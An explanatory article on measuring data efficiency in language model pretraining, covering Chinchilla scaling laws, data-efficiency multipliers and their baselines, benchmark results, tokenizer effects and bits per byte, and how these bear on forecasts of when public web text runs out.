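# Data efficiency in language model training and the exhaustion of public text

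## What data efficiency is and why it bears on the supply of text

In language model training, data efficiency measures how much distinct text a training method needs to reach a given quality. A method that gets the same result from half the text is twice as data-efficient.

Developers train large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, mostly on text that people wrote and put on the public web. The computation they use for training grows about fourfold a year while web text grows by about 3%, according to figures that Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) cite in *Pre-training under infinite compute*. If both trends hold, the largest training runs will eventually need all the public text that exists. Better data efficiency could delay that point, but "needs less data" can mean several things, and some of them would not reduce the demand for public text.

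### Tokens, parameters and epochs

A language model reads text as tokens, each usually a word or part of a word. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) estimate in *Will we run out of data?* that a token averages about 0.8 English words. A training set of 100 million tokens therefore holds about 80 million words, roughly the length of a thousand novels.

The model is a large collection of numbers called parameters. During training, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next in a passage, and the training algorithm then adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that did come next. One full pass over the training set is called an epoch.

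If a developer trains a model on 100 million unique tokens for eight epochs, the model processes 800 million tokens. Every occurrence of "the" in the text counts as a unique token, but rereading the text adds none. Papers and press releases use "training tokens" for either number. This caused little confusion when most developers of large models trained for a single epoch, because the two numbers were the same. With repeated text, they can differ by a factor of ten or more. Kim and colleagues trained their best single 300-million-parameter model on 200 million unique tokens for 16 epochs, so it processed 3.2 billion tokens.

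Researchers judge a model by how well it predicts text that they set aside before training. The average error on this text is the validation loss, and lower is better. The error on each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, so a loss of 3 corresponds to a typical probability of about 5% and a loss of 2 to about 14%. The text has to be new to the model because a model trained many times on the same pages can memorize them, and then its error on those pages keeps falling while its error on everything else rises.

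### How loss depends on model size and text

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a formula to the losses. Researchers call it the Chinchilla scaling law, after the model that the team built to test its conclusions:

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

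Here $L$ is the loss, $N$ the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. The other five symbols are constants the researchers estimate from their runs.

The term $E$ is the lowest loss any model could reach. Text is partly unpredictable, so even an ideal predictor would make some errors, however much data or computation it used. The term $A/N^{\alpha}$ is the penalty for using a finite model, and it shrinks as the model grows. The term $B/D^{\beta}$ is the penalty for training on a finite amount of text. These two penalties make up the reducible loss.

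The constants in the original paper were wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) refitted the formula to 240 data points recovered from one of the original paper's figures. They traced the bad fit to an optimizer that had stopped too early and to rounding in the printed values. Their corrected constants are $E = 1.8172$, $A = 482.01$, $\alpha = 0.3478$, $B = 2085.43$ and $\beta = 0.3658$.

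With these constants, one can calculate how far the loss falls when a model trains on more text. The Chinchilla model had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its model-size penalty is 0.082 and its data penalty is 0.075, for a total loss of about 1.974. Doubling the text with another 1.4 trillion tokens cuts the data penalty to 0.058 and the total loss to 1.957. This reduction is less than 1% of the total loss but 11% of the reducible loss, which is the sum of the two penalties.

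All the runs used to fit the formula trained on less than one epoch of data, so $D$ counted both unique tokens and processed tokens. As Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, the formula therefore treats 800 million fresh tokens the same as 100 million tokens read eight times. They also found that, in heavily repeated training, the penalty for scarce text grows with model size. The formula cannot reproduce this because its data term does not contain $N$. It is a good guide to how much fresh text a run needs, but it poorly predicts the effect of a shortage.

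### Why more computation calls for more text

Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so the compute budget is roughly $C = 6ND$. A developer with a fixed budget has to choose between a larger model that reads less and a smaller model that reads more. The loss is lowest where shifting a little of the budget either way gains exactly as much as it costs, which happens when

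$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}} = \frac{\beta B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Since $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are nearly equal, $N$ and $D$ have to grow at nearly the same rate to keep the two sides in balance. Each therefore grows roughly as the square root of compute. Researchers call this split compute-optimal training, and in the Chinchilla work it comes to about 20 tokens per parameter. (The uncorrected constants implied about 70, which would nearly double the text that a given budget calls for.) Substituting $N = D/20$ into the budget gives the demand for text directly:

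$$D = \sqrt{\tfrac{20}{6}\,C}$$

Hoffmann and colleagues projected that a compute-optimal model with 1 billion parameters would be trained on about 20 billion tokens, one with 10 billion parameters on 205 billion tokens, and one with a trillion parameters on 21 trillion tokens. The amount of text grows tenfold for each hundredfold increase in compute. If compute grows fourfold a year, the demand for text doubles every year, while the supply grows by a few per cent.

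Extra compute lowers the loss more when it is split between a larger model and more text than when it all goes into a larger model. At a hundred times Chinchilla's budget, using ten times the parameters and ten times the text lowers the reducible loss from 0.157 to 0.069. Putting all the extra compute into parameters lowers it only to 0.092, and 0.075 of that is the data penalty, which a larger model cannot reduce. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in their summary of *Will we run out of data?*, estimated that growing the model on a fixed text supply is worth at most about two orders of magnitude of extra compute before the gains level off.

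Commercial practice increases the demand for text. Small models are cheaper to run, so many developers train them on far more than 20 tokens per parameter and accept a somewhat worse result for their training budget. With the same training compute, using 100 tokens per parameter instead of 20 takes about 2.2 times as much text (the square root of five).

### The question an exhaustion forecast asks

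An exhaustion forecast estimates the year in which the training set of the largest run will contain as many tokens as the effective stock of public human text. The effective stock is the amount left after the forecaster discards low-quality text, adjusted for repeated use. The largest training sets have grown quickly. Villalobos and colleagues, who work with the research institute Epoch AI, gave 2028 as the median year in their 2024 revision, with a range from 2026 to 2032. At that point a single run would use all the usable public text, but progress could continue because developers could still enlarge their models, turn to other kinds of data, or get more out of each token.

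### The data-efficiency multiplier

Researchers measure data efficiency by asking how much text a baseline method would need to match a new method's result. Kim and colleagues train the baseline on several amounts of text and fit a curve of its loss against the amount. They then train the new method on $U$ unique tokens, record its validation loss, and use the curve to find the amount $U'$ at which the baseline would reach that loss. $U'$ is the effective data, and $U'/U$ is the data-efficiency multiplier.

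In the Chinchilla example, a method that reached a loss of 1.957 from 1.4 trillion unique tokens would have a multiplier of 2 and effective data of 2.8 trillion. That doubling corresponds to a reduction in loss of 0.017, so a small error in measuring the loss can cause a large error in the multiplier.

The data-efficiency multiplier compares a new method with a baseline, so a weak baseline inflates it. A claim of "five times more data-efficient" has no definite meaning without a stated baseline.

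### Three different savings

A training method can reduce the unique tokens, processed tokens or compute a model needs, but reducing one may leave the others unchanged or increase them.

Training on the same text more than once reduces the amount of unique text a model needs, but not the compute. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) compared two identical models of 8.7 billion parameters, one trained for four epochs on 44 billion unique tokens and the other for one epoch on 178 billion. The two runs processed nearly the same number of tokens and used the same compute. The model trained on a quarter of the unique text finished with a validation loss only 0.5% higher. Beyond four epochs, further repetition brings diminishing returns.

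Now suppose the developer with 100 million tokens and eight epochs switches to a better optimizer and reaches the same loss in four. The model processes half as many tokens and the run costs half as much. A paper could fairly describe this as "learning from half the tokens", but the developer still needs all 100 million unique tokens.

Saving compute can use up text faster. The best example is Chinchilla, which was one of the field's major gains in compute efficiency but used text less efficiently than its predecessor, Gopher. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla outperformed it on a similar compute budget with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. Under the corrected formula, a compute-optimal run could match Gopher's loss with about half the compute, but it would need about 0.9 trillion tokens, three times as many as Gopher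 used.

Xu and colleagues instead use more computation per training step to get more from the same text. Their model predicts each passage twice, once as written and once with some of the tokens masked, which discourages memorization. They estimate that the method is equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much unique text.

The stock of text lasts longer only if training needs fewer unique tokens. The well-documented fall in the compute needed for a given level of performance therefore can't be applied directly to the exhaustion date. Villalobos and colleagues cite an estimate that this compute requirement falls by about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, a factor of 2.5, but say that they do not know what fraction of the reduction comes from better use of data. Some of the reduction came from using more data, as with Chinchilla.

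### From a claim to a number of years

Converting a headline claim into a delay in the exhaustion date takes five steps. The order matters because each step can change the number used in the next.

1. Measure the gain as a data-efficiency multiplier, on held-out text and against a stated baseline. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, compare each repeated run both with one epoch on the same text and with an equal number of fresh tokens. Against the first reference a second epoch usually looks like a gain, and against the second it usually looks like a small loss, though the run is the same.

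2. Fix the unit. Check that the claim concerns unique tokens, and check how the researchers cut their text into tokens. Common tokenizers, the programs that do the cutting, produce between 0.2 and 0.5 tokens per byte of text according to Villalobos and colleagues, so the same corpus can differ by a factor of 2.5 in its token count.

3. Remove what the forecast has already counted. The effective stock includes an allowance for repeated use of up to five times. If the baseline reads its text only once, part of the multiplier may be ordinary repetition, and applying all of it to the effective stock would count that part twice.

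4. Test the gain at scale. Kim and colleagues did most of their work with 200 million tokens, while Llama 3, a model that Meta released in 2024, trained on 15 trillion, or 75,000 times as many. A gain that shrinks even slightly with each tenfold increase may have little left at the end.

5. Convert what remains into years. Demand grows by a factor each year, so the delay depends on the logarithm of the multiplier. If demand grows 2.4 times a year and the stock stays fixed, a multiplier of 2.4 buys one year, and buying two years takes a multiplier of nearly 6.

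## How to measure a gain in data efficiency

A data-efficiency multiplier depends as much on the baseline's loss curve as on the new method, and most problems with reported multipliers come from that curve.

### Reading a multiplier off a curve

1. Choose the baseline, and fix the validation text and the tokenizer. Losses from different tokenizers are not comparable.
2. Train the baseline on several amounts of unique text, going far enough that it beats the new method at the largest amount.
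3. Train the new method on $U$ unique tokens and measure its loss on the same validation text.
4. Find the two baseline runs whose losses lie on either side of that loss, interpolate between them, and divide the resulting token count by $U$.

Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026), a public benchmark, is a good example. Every entrant trains on the same 100 million tokens from FineWeb, a collection of filtered web text, and the lowest validation loss wins. The main track allows almost unlimited computation, with an initial ceiling of 64 H100 processors for seven days, about 100,000 times the compute of a small one-epoch run. Three other tracks allow 15 minutes, one hour or two hours on a single machine with eight H100s.

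*q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026) gives the reference curve that converts a Slowrun loss into a multiplier. The curve comes from nanochat, an open-source codebase for training small language models, and uses the best of three model sizes at each token count. The right-hand column, calculated from the other two, shows how much the multiplier changes per 0.01 of loss between each row and the one above it.

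| Training tokens | Nanochat loss | Multiplier per 0.01 of loss |
|---|---|---|
| 100M | 4.7324 | – |
| 200M | 3.8834 | 0.01 |
| 400M | 3.3673 | 0.04 |
| 600M | 3.1999 | 0.12 |
| 800M | 3.1257 | 0.27 |
| 1.0B | 3.0462 | 0.25 |
| 1.2B | 3.0026 | 0.46 |
| 1.4B | 2.9668 | 0.56 |
| 1.6B | 2.9470 | 1.01 |
| 1.8B | 2.9126 | 0.58 |
| 2.0B | 2.8917 | 0.96 |

The q0 method, which combines the predictions of many models saved during training, reached a loss of 3.0034 on 100 million tokens. That is 98% of the way from nanochat's loss at 1.0 billion tokens to its loss at 1.2 billion. Nanochat would therefore need about 1.196 billion tokens to match q0, which gives a multiplier of 12.0. A longer q0 run reached 2.9870, which is 44% of the way from nanochat's loss at 1.2 billion tokens to its loss at 1.4 billion and gives a multiplier of 12.9.

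Drawing straight lines between points slightly overstates the multiplier where the curve bends sharply, because the true curve lies below those lines. At a loss of 3.802, a straight line gives a multiplier of 2.3, while interpolating on the logarithm of the token count gives 2.2. The difference is negligible above a billion tokens.

### Why small differences in loss become large multipliers

Suppose that both methods follow a power law in unique tokens, with the same floor $E$ and the same exponent $\alpha$:

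$$L_{\text{baseline}}(D) = E + \frac{A_{\text{baseline}}}{D^{\alpha}}, \qquad L_{\text{new}}(D) = E + \frac{A_{\text{new}}}{D^{\alpha}}$$

Setting the baseline's loss on the effective data $U'$ equal to the new method's loss on $U$ removes the floor:

$$\frac{A_{\text{baseline}}}{U'^{\alpha}} = \frac{A_{\text{new}}}{U^{\alpha}} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \frac{U'}{U} = \left(\frac{A_{\text{baseline}}}{A_{\text{new}}}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

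The right-hand side doesn't depend on $U$, so the multiplier is the same at every amount of text. Kim and colleagues print the fraction inverted, so a reader who keeps the labels from earlier in their paper, where $A_1$ is the baseline, will get the reciprocal of this multiplier.

Their fitted exponents lie between 0.23 and 0.24, and $1/0.235$ is about 4.3. Raising a ratio to that power greatly magnifies it, so a method that cuts the reducible loss by 10% is worth 1.6 times the data, a 15% cut 2 times, and a 32% cut about 5.2 times.

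The last of these is close to their headline result. At 200 million tokens, their standard recipe reaches a loss of 3.75, and they estimate that their best recipe would approach 3.17. With a floor of 1.93, the reducible loss falls by 32%, from 1.82 to 1.24. They report a multiplier of 5.17.

The conversion depends on the loss floor and the exponent, neither of which can be observed directly. The fitted floors range from 1.89 to 1.96, and moving the floor across that range changes the multiplier from 4.9 to 5.3. The exponent matters more. With the corrected Chinchilla exponent of 0.366, a 32% cut would be equivalent to only 2.9 times the data. If the two methods have different floors or exponents, the multiplier also changes with the amount of text, so a single number applies only to the token count at which the researchers measured it.

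### A weak baseline

Nanochat is an easy reference to beat. Mandal and colleagues also trained their 1.8-billion-parameter model in the ordinary way on the same 100 million tokens, without combining models. Its loss was 3.802 after one epoch, which corresponds to a data efficiency gain of 2.3 times on the nanochat table, and 3.365 after four epochs, or 4.0 times. So a factor of 4 out of q0's 12 comes from using a different model and optimizer and repeating the data, before q0's own methods are applied. If that fourfold advantage held at larger token counts, q0 would be about 3 times as data-efficient as ordinary four-epoch training.

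The gain is even smaller against a serious competitor. Mandal and colleagues compare q0 with a plain ensemble of eight models, each trained for 32 epochs. That ensemble scores 3.0476, which corresponds to 10.0 times on the nanochat table. With the same total number of epochs, q0 reaches 12 times, a gain of about 1.2 times over the ensemble. Both 12 and 1.2 are correct for the same run, but they are measured against different baselines.

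The early Slowrun claims used more than one reference. The starting entry, a single 2.7-billion-parameter model with a loss of 3.402, came with a claim of 2.4 times the data efficiency, but the nanochat table gives 3.9 times for that loss. The reference behind the 2.4 figure must have been stronger than nanochat, reaching 3.402 with about 240 million tokens, while nanochat needs 387 million. It was apparently modded-nanogpt, which grew out of a public contest to train a small model in the least time.

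In March 2026 Q Labs announced a multiplier of 10 for an ensemble with 18 billion parameters in total, measured against "a standard LM baseline" trained on 1 billion tokens. The record from that day has a loss of 3.045, and nanochat reaches 3.0462 at 1 billion tokens, so this claim does fit the nanochat table. On that table alone, the multiplier rose from 3.9 to 10.1 in three weeks, an improvement of 2.6 times. Comparing 2.4 with 10 would overstate the improvement as fourfold.

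Poor tuning can even reverse a ranking. Xu and colleagues re-examined diffusion language models, which learn to fill in masked tokens instead of predicting the next one. Earlier papers had found them better than ordinary models when text is scarce. With the conventional weight decay of 0.1 (a penalty that shrinks the model's weights to limit memorization), Xu and colleagues also found diffusion ahead on 100 million unique tokens, with a loss of 3.60 against 3.88 for the ordinary model. Much stronger weight decay lowered the ordinary model's loss to 3.42 and diffusion's to 3.48. Since the diffusion figure is only an upper bound on that model's true loss, the two are about level, and most of diffusion's apparent advantage came from poor regularization of the ordinary model.

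A second multiplier from Kim and colleagues, 17.5 on mathematical text, has a similar weakness. They took an existing 3-billion-parameter model, continued its training on 4 billion tokens of maths text, and combined eight models made this way. The combination averaged 40.6% on three maths benchmarks, compared with 39.2% for a single model trained on the full 73 billion tokens with default settings. Smaller batches alone raised the score on the 4-billion-token set from 30.6% to 34.5%, but the 73-billion-token run did not use them. Kim and colleagues also tested only these two amounts of text, so nobody knows how much a well-tuned baseline would have needed.

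For an exhaustion forecast, the right baseline is a tuned recipe that repeats its text as often as the effective stock already assumes.

### A flat reference curve

An error of 0.01 in the loss changes the multiplier by a few hundredths near the top of the nanochat table, but by a whole unit between 1.4 and 1.6 billion tokens. Better methods land on flatter parts of the curve, so their multipliers are less precise.

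Mandal and colleagues trained each configuration once. In spot checks, repeated runs gave losses within about 0.001 of each other, a difference that changes a multiplier near 12 by only 0.05. The reference curve has larger errors. A smooth learning curve flattens steadily, so each extra 200 million tokens should lower the loss by less than the last. In the table, going from 1.4 to 1.6 billion tokens lowers the loss by 0.020, but going from 1.6 to 1.8 billion lowers it by 0.034. At least one of those three losses must be off by about 0.004 or more. An error of 0.004 near 1.3 billion tokens would change the multiplier by 0.2, so 12.9 is better read as "about 13". Training several runs per point and fitting a smooth curve through them would make the estimate more reliable.

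### Fitted limits and trained models

Kim and colleagues extrapolated their multiplier of 5.17, and nobody has trained a system that achieves it. They fitted a curve to the loss of ensembles as the number of models grew and took its limit. They then fitted a second curve to those limits as the models grew larger, and took the limit of that curve. The best ensemble they trained, five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, has a multiplier of 3.75. The gap is narrower for single models with strong regularization, where the multiplier is 2.29 at the limit and 2.09 for the best trained model.

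The fits are poorly constrained because each curve in model size has three free constants and only four points. Across three random seeds, the limit for single models varied by up to 0.02, enough to change the 2.29 by about 0.13.

Measuring a gain can also require extrapolating the baseline curve. Kim and colleagues trained their baseline models on 200 million to 1.6 billion tokens. A multiplier of 5.17 at 200 million unique tokens corresponds to 1.03 billion baseline tokens, which is within that range, but at 400 million it corresponds to 2.07 billion, which is above it. The fivefold gains they report at larger token counts therefore depend on a part of the baseline curve they did not test.

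How far to trust such an extension depends on the formula. Xu and colleagues fitted their baseline, in the limit of very large models, as

$$L(U) = 0.306 + 2.249\,U^{-0.125}$$

with $U$ in billions of unique tokens. Kim and colleagues studied much the same recipe on text from the same corpus, and their fitted floor is near 1.9 instead of 0.3. A few hundred million tokens' worth of runs says very little about where a curve ends up.

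Xu and colleagues used the Chinchilla formula to estimate that their masking method is worth 1.28 to 1.34 times the data. They tried three other formulas, and all three gave larger multipliers at 400 million tokens. Their choice is defensible, because the Chinchilla formula best predicted the 400-million-token losses from the smaller runs. But it missed the baseline losses by 0.027 on a typical run, and the masking method lowered the loss by only about 0.03 in their largest models, so error in the fitted curve could account for the whole gain.

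A multiplier also depends on how much computation the developer can use. The best Slowrun entries by early May 2026 all trained on the same 100 million tokens, but their losses were 3.332 in the 15-minute track, 3.195 in the one-hour track, 3.144 in the two-hour track and 3.001 in the unlimited track, where the entry took 68 hours on four machines. On the nanochat table, these losses correspond to multipliers of about 4.4 (15-minute), 6.1 (one-hour), 7.5 (two-hour) and 12.1 (unlimited).

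### Loss and benchmark scores

The same procedure works with test accuracy in place of loss, but it often gives a different multiplier. Mandal and colleagues tested the longer q0 run on multiple-choice questions about school science (ARC-Easy and SciQ) and everyday physical reasoning (PIQA). The multiplier was 13.2 on ARC-Easy, 14.7 on PIQA, 19.9 on SciQ and 16.0 on average accuracy, compared with 12.9 on validation loss.

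Preferring the multiplier of 16 would be a mistake. The standard errors on these scores are 0.010 to 0.013, and nanochat's PIQA accuracy rises by only 0.0065 between 1.0 and 1.6 billion tokens, so an error of one standard error can shift that multiplier by more than 6. The longer run also did worse than the shorter one on PIQA (14.7 against 17.0), despite its lower validation loss.

The accuracy curves do not rise steadily. Nanochat scores 0.4790 on ARC-Easy with 800 million tokens, 0.4832 with 1 billion, 0.4777 with 1.2 billion and 0.5046 with 1.4 billion. The plain ensemble's score of 0.4781 matches the curve at about 790 million tokens and again at about 1.2 billion, so its multiplier could be 7.9 or 12. Mandal and colleagues report 7.9 for the ensemble and 12.7 for q0 at the same number of epochs, but the two accuracies differ by 0.0084, less than one standard error.

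Benchmarks are still worth running, because a method might lower the loss without improving anything a user would notice. Kim and colleagues chose their recipe by validation loss and only then evaluated on the same three benchmarks, where the models with lower loss did better on average. That is good evidence that the gain is real, but validation loss gives a much better estimate of its size.

### What a reported multiplier must state

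- The baseline by name, with its model sizes, epochs and regularization, and whether the researchers tuned it as carefully as the new method.
- The losses themselves, so that a reader can redo the division with another reference.
- The token counts at which the researchers trained the baseline, and whether the match falls between two of them or beyond the last.
- Every unique token the method used. Mandal and colleagues fit q0's ensemble weights on about 132,000 extra tokens, a negligible 0.13% of the training set, but a method that relies on a helper model may owe far more to that model's training text.
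- Whether the figure belongs to a trained model or to the limit of a fitted curve.
- The spread between repeated runs, for the baseline as well as the new method, converted into units of the multiplier.
- The measure: validation loss on text from the same source, or accuracy on named benchmarks with standard errors.
- The compute spent on training, and how many models must run to produce each prediction.

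## Counting text when tokenizers differ

Researchers usually state data-efficiency multipliers, text stocks and training-set sizes in tokens, but how much text a token holds depends on the tokenizer.

### How byte-pair encoding builds a vocabulary

Computers store text as bytes. In the standard encoding, an English letter or a space takes one byte and a Chinese character takes three. Most language models group these bytes into tokens with byte-pair encoding (BPE), an algorithm that began in data compression in 1994. Liu, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *SuperBPE*, describe how it builds a vocabulary, the fixed list of tokens that a model can read:

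1. Split a sample of text at the spaces, so that no token can run from one word into the next.
2. Split each word into single bytes. The starting vocabulary is the set of all bytes.
3. Find the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often and merge it into one new token everywhere. If that pair is "t" and "he", then "the" joins the vocabulary.
4. Repeat until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size.

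The same page gives different token counts because developers choose different vocabulary sizes and run the algorithm on different samples. A larger vocabulary has room for longer tokens, but with diminishing returns. Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws with Vocabulary*, fitted the number of tokens per character at vocabulary size $V$ as

$$f(V) = 0.0064\,(\ln V)^2 - 0.1581\,\ln V + 1.2047$$

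This works out to 3.0 characters per token for a vocabulary of 4,000, 3.9 for 32,000 and 4.3 for 128,000. Ordinary BPE tokens can't extend across spaces, which limits their average length. On Liu and colleagues' text, even a vocabulary containing every word would average 4.68 bytes per token.

BPE usually doesn't let a token span a space, which limits how much text each token can hold. The SuperBPE tokenizer drops that rule partway through building its vocabulary, so common phrases such as "by the way" can become single tokens. The sentence "By the way, I am a fan of the Milky Way." is 40 bytes long. BPE splits it into 13 tokens and SuperBPE into 7.

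### Converting tokens to bytes

Villalobos and colleagues use a central value of 4 bytes per token, with a 95% interval of 2 to 5. A petabyte of text (a million gigabytes) is 250 trillion tokens at the central value, and the interval gives a range of 200 trillion to 500 trillion.

The forecast's estimate of the stock starts from web pages and bytes per page, and is converted to tokens only in the last step. Its estimate of demand uses the sizes of real training sets, which developers normally count with their own tokenizers. The mismatch is usually small. Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues (2024) report in *Byte Latent Transformer* that Meta's tokenizer averaged 3.7 bytes per token for Llama 2 and 4.4 for Llama 3. At 4.4 bytes each, Llama 3's 15 trillion training tokens are about 66 terabytes of text, or 16.5 trillion tokens at the forecast's 4 bytes. With demand growing 2.4 times a year, that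 10% difference shifts the projected exhaustion date by little more than a month. A mismatch across the whole range would shift it by about a year.

A new tokenizer can also create the false appearance of a gain. Suppose there are 400 terabytes of usable text and the largest run needs 40. At 4 bytes per token, the stock is 100 trillion tokens and the run needs 10 trillion. If a developer adopts a tokenizer that packs a third more text into each token, the run needs only 7.5 trillion tokens, but the stock also shrinks to 75 trillion, so the run still uses a tenth of it. Anyone who compares the new demand with the old stock will wrongly conclude that the run needs a quarter less text and that exhaustion is about four months further away.

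The new tokenizer could even use up text faster. A developer who trains a 70-billion-parameter model at 20 tokens per parameter needs 1.4 trillion tokens with either tokenizer, which is 5.6 terabytes of text with the old one and 7.5 terabytes with the new one.

### Bits per byte

Losses have the same problem. A longer token is harder to predict because it covers more text, so a model with long tokens has a higher loss per token even when it predicts the text equally well. Bits per byte corrects for this. If $\ell$ is the average loss per token and $b$ the average number of bytes per token on the validation text, then

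$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{\ell}{b \ln 2}$$

Dividing the loss by $\ln 2$ converts it from natural-log units to bits, and dividing by $b$ gives the loss per byte. An uncompressed byte takes 8 bits, so a model that scores 0.75 bits per byte could in principle compress the text to about 9% of its original size.

Two of Liu and colleagues' models show how misleading the uncorrected loss can be. One used BPE at 4.46 bytes per token and the other a version of SuperBPE at 6.09. Working back from their published results, the losses per token come to about 2.308 and 3.158, which makes the SuperBPE model look far worse. The conversion gives

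$$\frac{2.308}{4.46 \times 0.693} = 0.747 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{3.158}{6.09 \times 0.693} = 0.748$$

so the two models predict text almost equally well.

### Compute savings that use more text

A better tokenizer could still help if it let a model learn more from each byte, but most of the evidence for new tokenizers concerns compute. A model does most of its arithmetic once per token, so splitting the same text into fewer tokens reduces the compute needed to process it. The developer can then use the saved compute to train on more text or to train a larger model.

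Liu and colleagues' two models each had 8 billion parameters and the same training compute. The SuperBPE model read about 41% more text for that compute, yet its bits per byte was slightly worse (0.7482 against 0.7465). However, it averaged 43.8% on 30 benchmark tasks, against 39.8% for the BPE model, with the largest gains on multiple-choice questions. Liu and colleagues suggest that benchmark results depend mostly on hard tokens, which SuperBPE predicts better, while the average loss includes many easy ones such as "the" and "of". That may be right, but the SuperBPE model's higher scores aren't evidence of data efficiency, because it was trained on more text.

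Pagnoni and colleagues found a similar trade-off with their Byte Latent Transformer, which reads raw bytes and has no vocabulary. A small network groups the bytes into patches, a large network processes the patches, and another small network turns the result back into bytes. One version with 8 billion parameters started a new patch at every space and averaged about 6 bytes per patch. On the same compute, it read 6 terabytes, while a model with the Llama 3 tokenizer read about 4.5, but it averaged 58.0 on seven tasks and the Llama 3 tokenizer model averaged 60.0.

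### Learning more from the same bytes

Tests that hold both the text and the compute fixed are more useful for a forecast. Tao and colleagues varied the vocabulary from 4,000 to 96,000 tokens in models with 33 million to 1.13 billion parameters outside the vocabulary, and counted their data in characters. They found that larger models need larger vocabularies, and estimated that the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 should have had a vocabulary of at least 216,000 tokens instead of 32,000.

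They tested the prediction on models of about 3 billion parameters and found a modest benefit. Raising the vocabulary from 32,000 to 35,000 lifted average accuracy from 47.9% to 48.5% on nearly the same amount of text (267 and 268 billion characters). The uncertainty on each of the seven tests was between 0.5 and 2.1 points, so the gain could be noise. They also found that the best vocabulary size is smaller when data is scarce, falling from 16,000 to 10,000 in a model with 302 million non-vocabulary parameters. When text is scarce, the best tokenizer may therefore be one that produces more tokens from it.

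Liu and colleagues also trained an 11-billion-parameter SuperBPE model on almost the same text and compute as the 8-billion-parameter BPE model. It reached 0.7445 bits per byte, compared with 0.7465 for the BPE model, but the corrected Chinchilla formula predicts a gain about three times as large from the extra parameters alone. The longer tokens seem to have allowed a bigger model for the same compute, but slightly reduced how much it learned from each byte.

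Byte-level models do somewhat better. When Pagnoni and colleagues placed patch boundaries where the next byte was hard to predict, their model averaged 61.1 on the seven tasks, against 60.0 for the token model with the same bytes and compute. More than half of that difference comes from one coding test. The researchers also let the byte model use shorter patches at test time, which improved its scores but required more computation.

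*Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling* (Hwang, Wang and Gu, 2025) reports the best result on English. Its model, H-Net, learns during training where to divide the bytes into chunks, and can group these chunks into larger ones. The paper compares H-Net with a 1.3-billion-parameter model that uses the GPT-2 tokenizer, matching the two on bytes and compute over about 100 billion tokens of educational web text. H-Net with two levels of chunks reached 0.715 bits per byte, against 0.730 for the token model. With one level it reached 0.728, only slightly better than the token model.

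By the corrected Chinchilla formula, the drop from 0.730 to 0.715 is about what training on twice as much text would achieve. But H-Net had 1.6 billion parameters, and by the same formula, its larger size accounts for nearly half of the drop. The rest, which comes from the way it processes text, is equivalent to having perhaps 1.5 times as much text. This estimate is rough because the formula comes from other text and another tokenizer. H-Net was also behind the token model for the first 30 billion bytes, so the gain may not appear with a small training set. The paper's "nearly 4×" improvement in data efficiency is for DNA sequences, so it has no bearing on the supply of human text.

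Simply replacing tokens with bytes gives worse results at equal compute. In the same study, a standard model that processed every byte separately scored 0.859, worse than the 0.756 of a token model with the same data and compute. More than doubling the byte model's compute lowered its score only to 0.845.

Work from 2026 also finds that byte-level gains require more compute. In *Byte Language Models* (2026), byte models have lower bits per byte at the same parameter count, but token models win at the same compute. The best byte models also generally use more text per parameter. *Breaking the Token Ceiling* (2026) holds the data fixed and trains two models of about a billion parameters each on the outputs of a teacher model. The one with a vocabulary of 261 symbols eventually outperforms the one with 128,256 tokens, using about 31% more compute. The extra compute may matter less in larger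 models. *The Efficiency Gap in Byte Modeling* (2026) reports that the gap shrinks with scale for models that predict text in order, but persists for masked diffusion models.

Some much larger claims of data efficiency don't count the text used to train an earlier model. *Distilling Token-Trained Models into Byte-Level Models* (2026) claims "unprecedented data efficiency" for a byte model that keeps most of its teacher's abilities after about 125 billion bytes of training. *Bolmo* (2025) converts an existing token model into a byte model using 39.3 billion tokens, less than 1% of a typical training budget. Both methods need little additional training, but they start from a model already trained on a full supply of text.

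### Languages that tokenizers split badly

A vocabulary built mostly from English has few long tokens for other scripts, so it breaks their text into small pieces. Villalobos and colleagues report that a GPT-4 tokenizer averages 4.41 characters per token on English web text and 2.1 on modern Chinese poetry, but the Chinese figure is more plausible in bytes. At three bytes per Chinese character, 2.1 characters would be 6.3 bytes per token, while Hwang and colleagues found that the Llama 3 tokenizer, which Meta designed for many languages, averages only 3.62 on Chinese.

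By these figures, a megabyte of English makes about 227,000 tokens and a megabyte of Chinese poetry about 476,000. The higher token count probably doesn't mean that the Chinese text has more content. Hwang and colleagues' token models scored 0.740 bits per byte on Chinese and 0.730 on English, so a byte holds about as much unpredictable content in either language.

This could noticeably inflate a token count of the whole web. About 45% of the pages in Common Crawl, the public archive behind most open web datasets, are in English. If the other 55% of the text had as few bytes per token as the Chinese poetry, the overall average would fall to about 2.7 bytes per token, and the stock would appear 45% larger than at 4 bytes per token. The true effect should be smaller, since tokenizers split many European languages much more efficiently than that.

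Byte-level models also offer the largest gains in these languages. On Chinese, H-Net lowered bits per byte by 5%, compared with 2% on English. Again, part of the gain comes from a larger model, because H-Net's longer chunks allowed 30 layers in its main network, compared with 15 in the token model. When translating Bengali into English, Pagnoni and colleagues' byte model scored 12.7 and the token model scored 4.7. The scores for Georgian were 7.4 and 1.7, but the gap was much smaller for German, at 42.0 and 41.3. The Bengali and Georgian scores are still very low, and the byte model did worse than the token model at translating English into Vietnamese and Thai.

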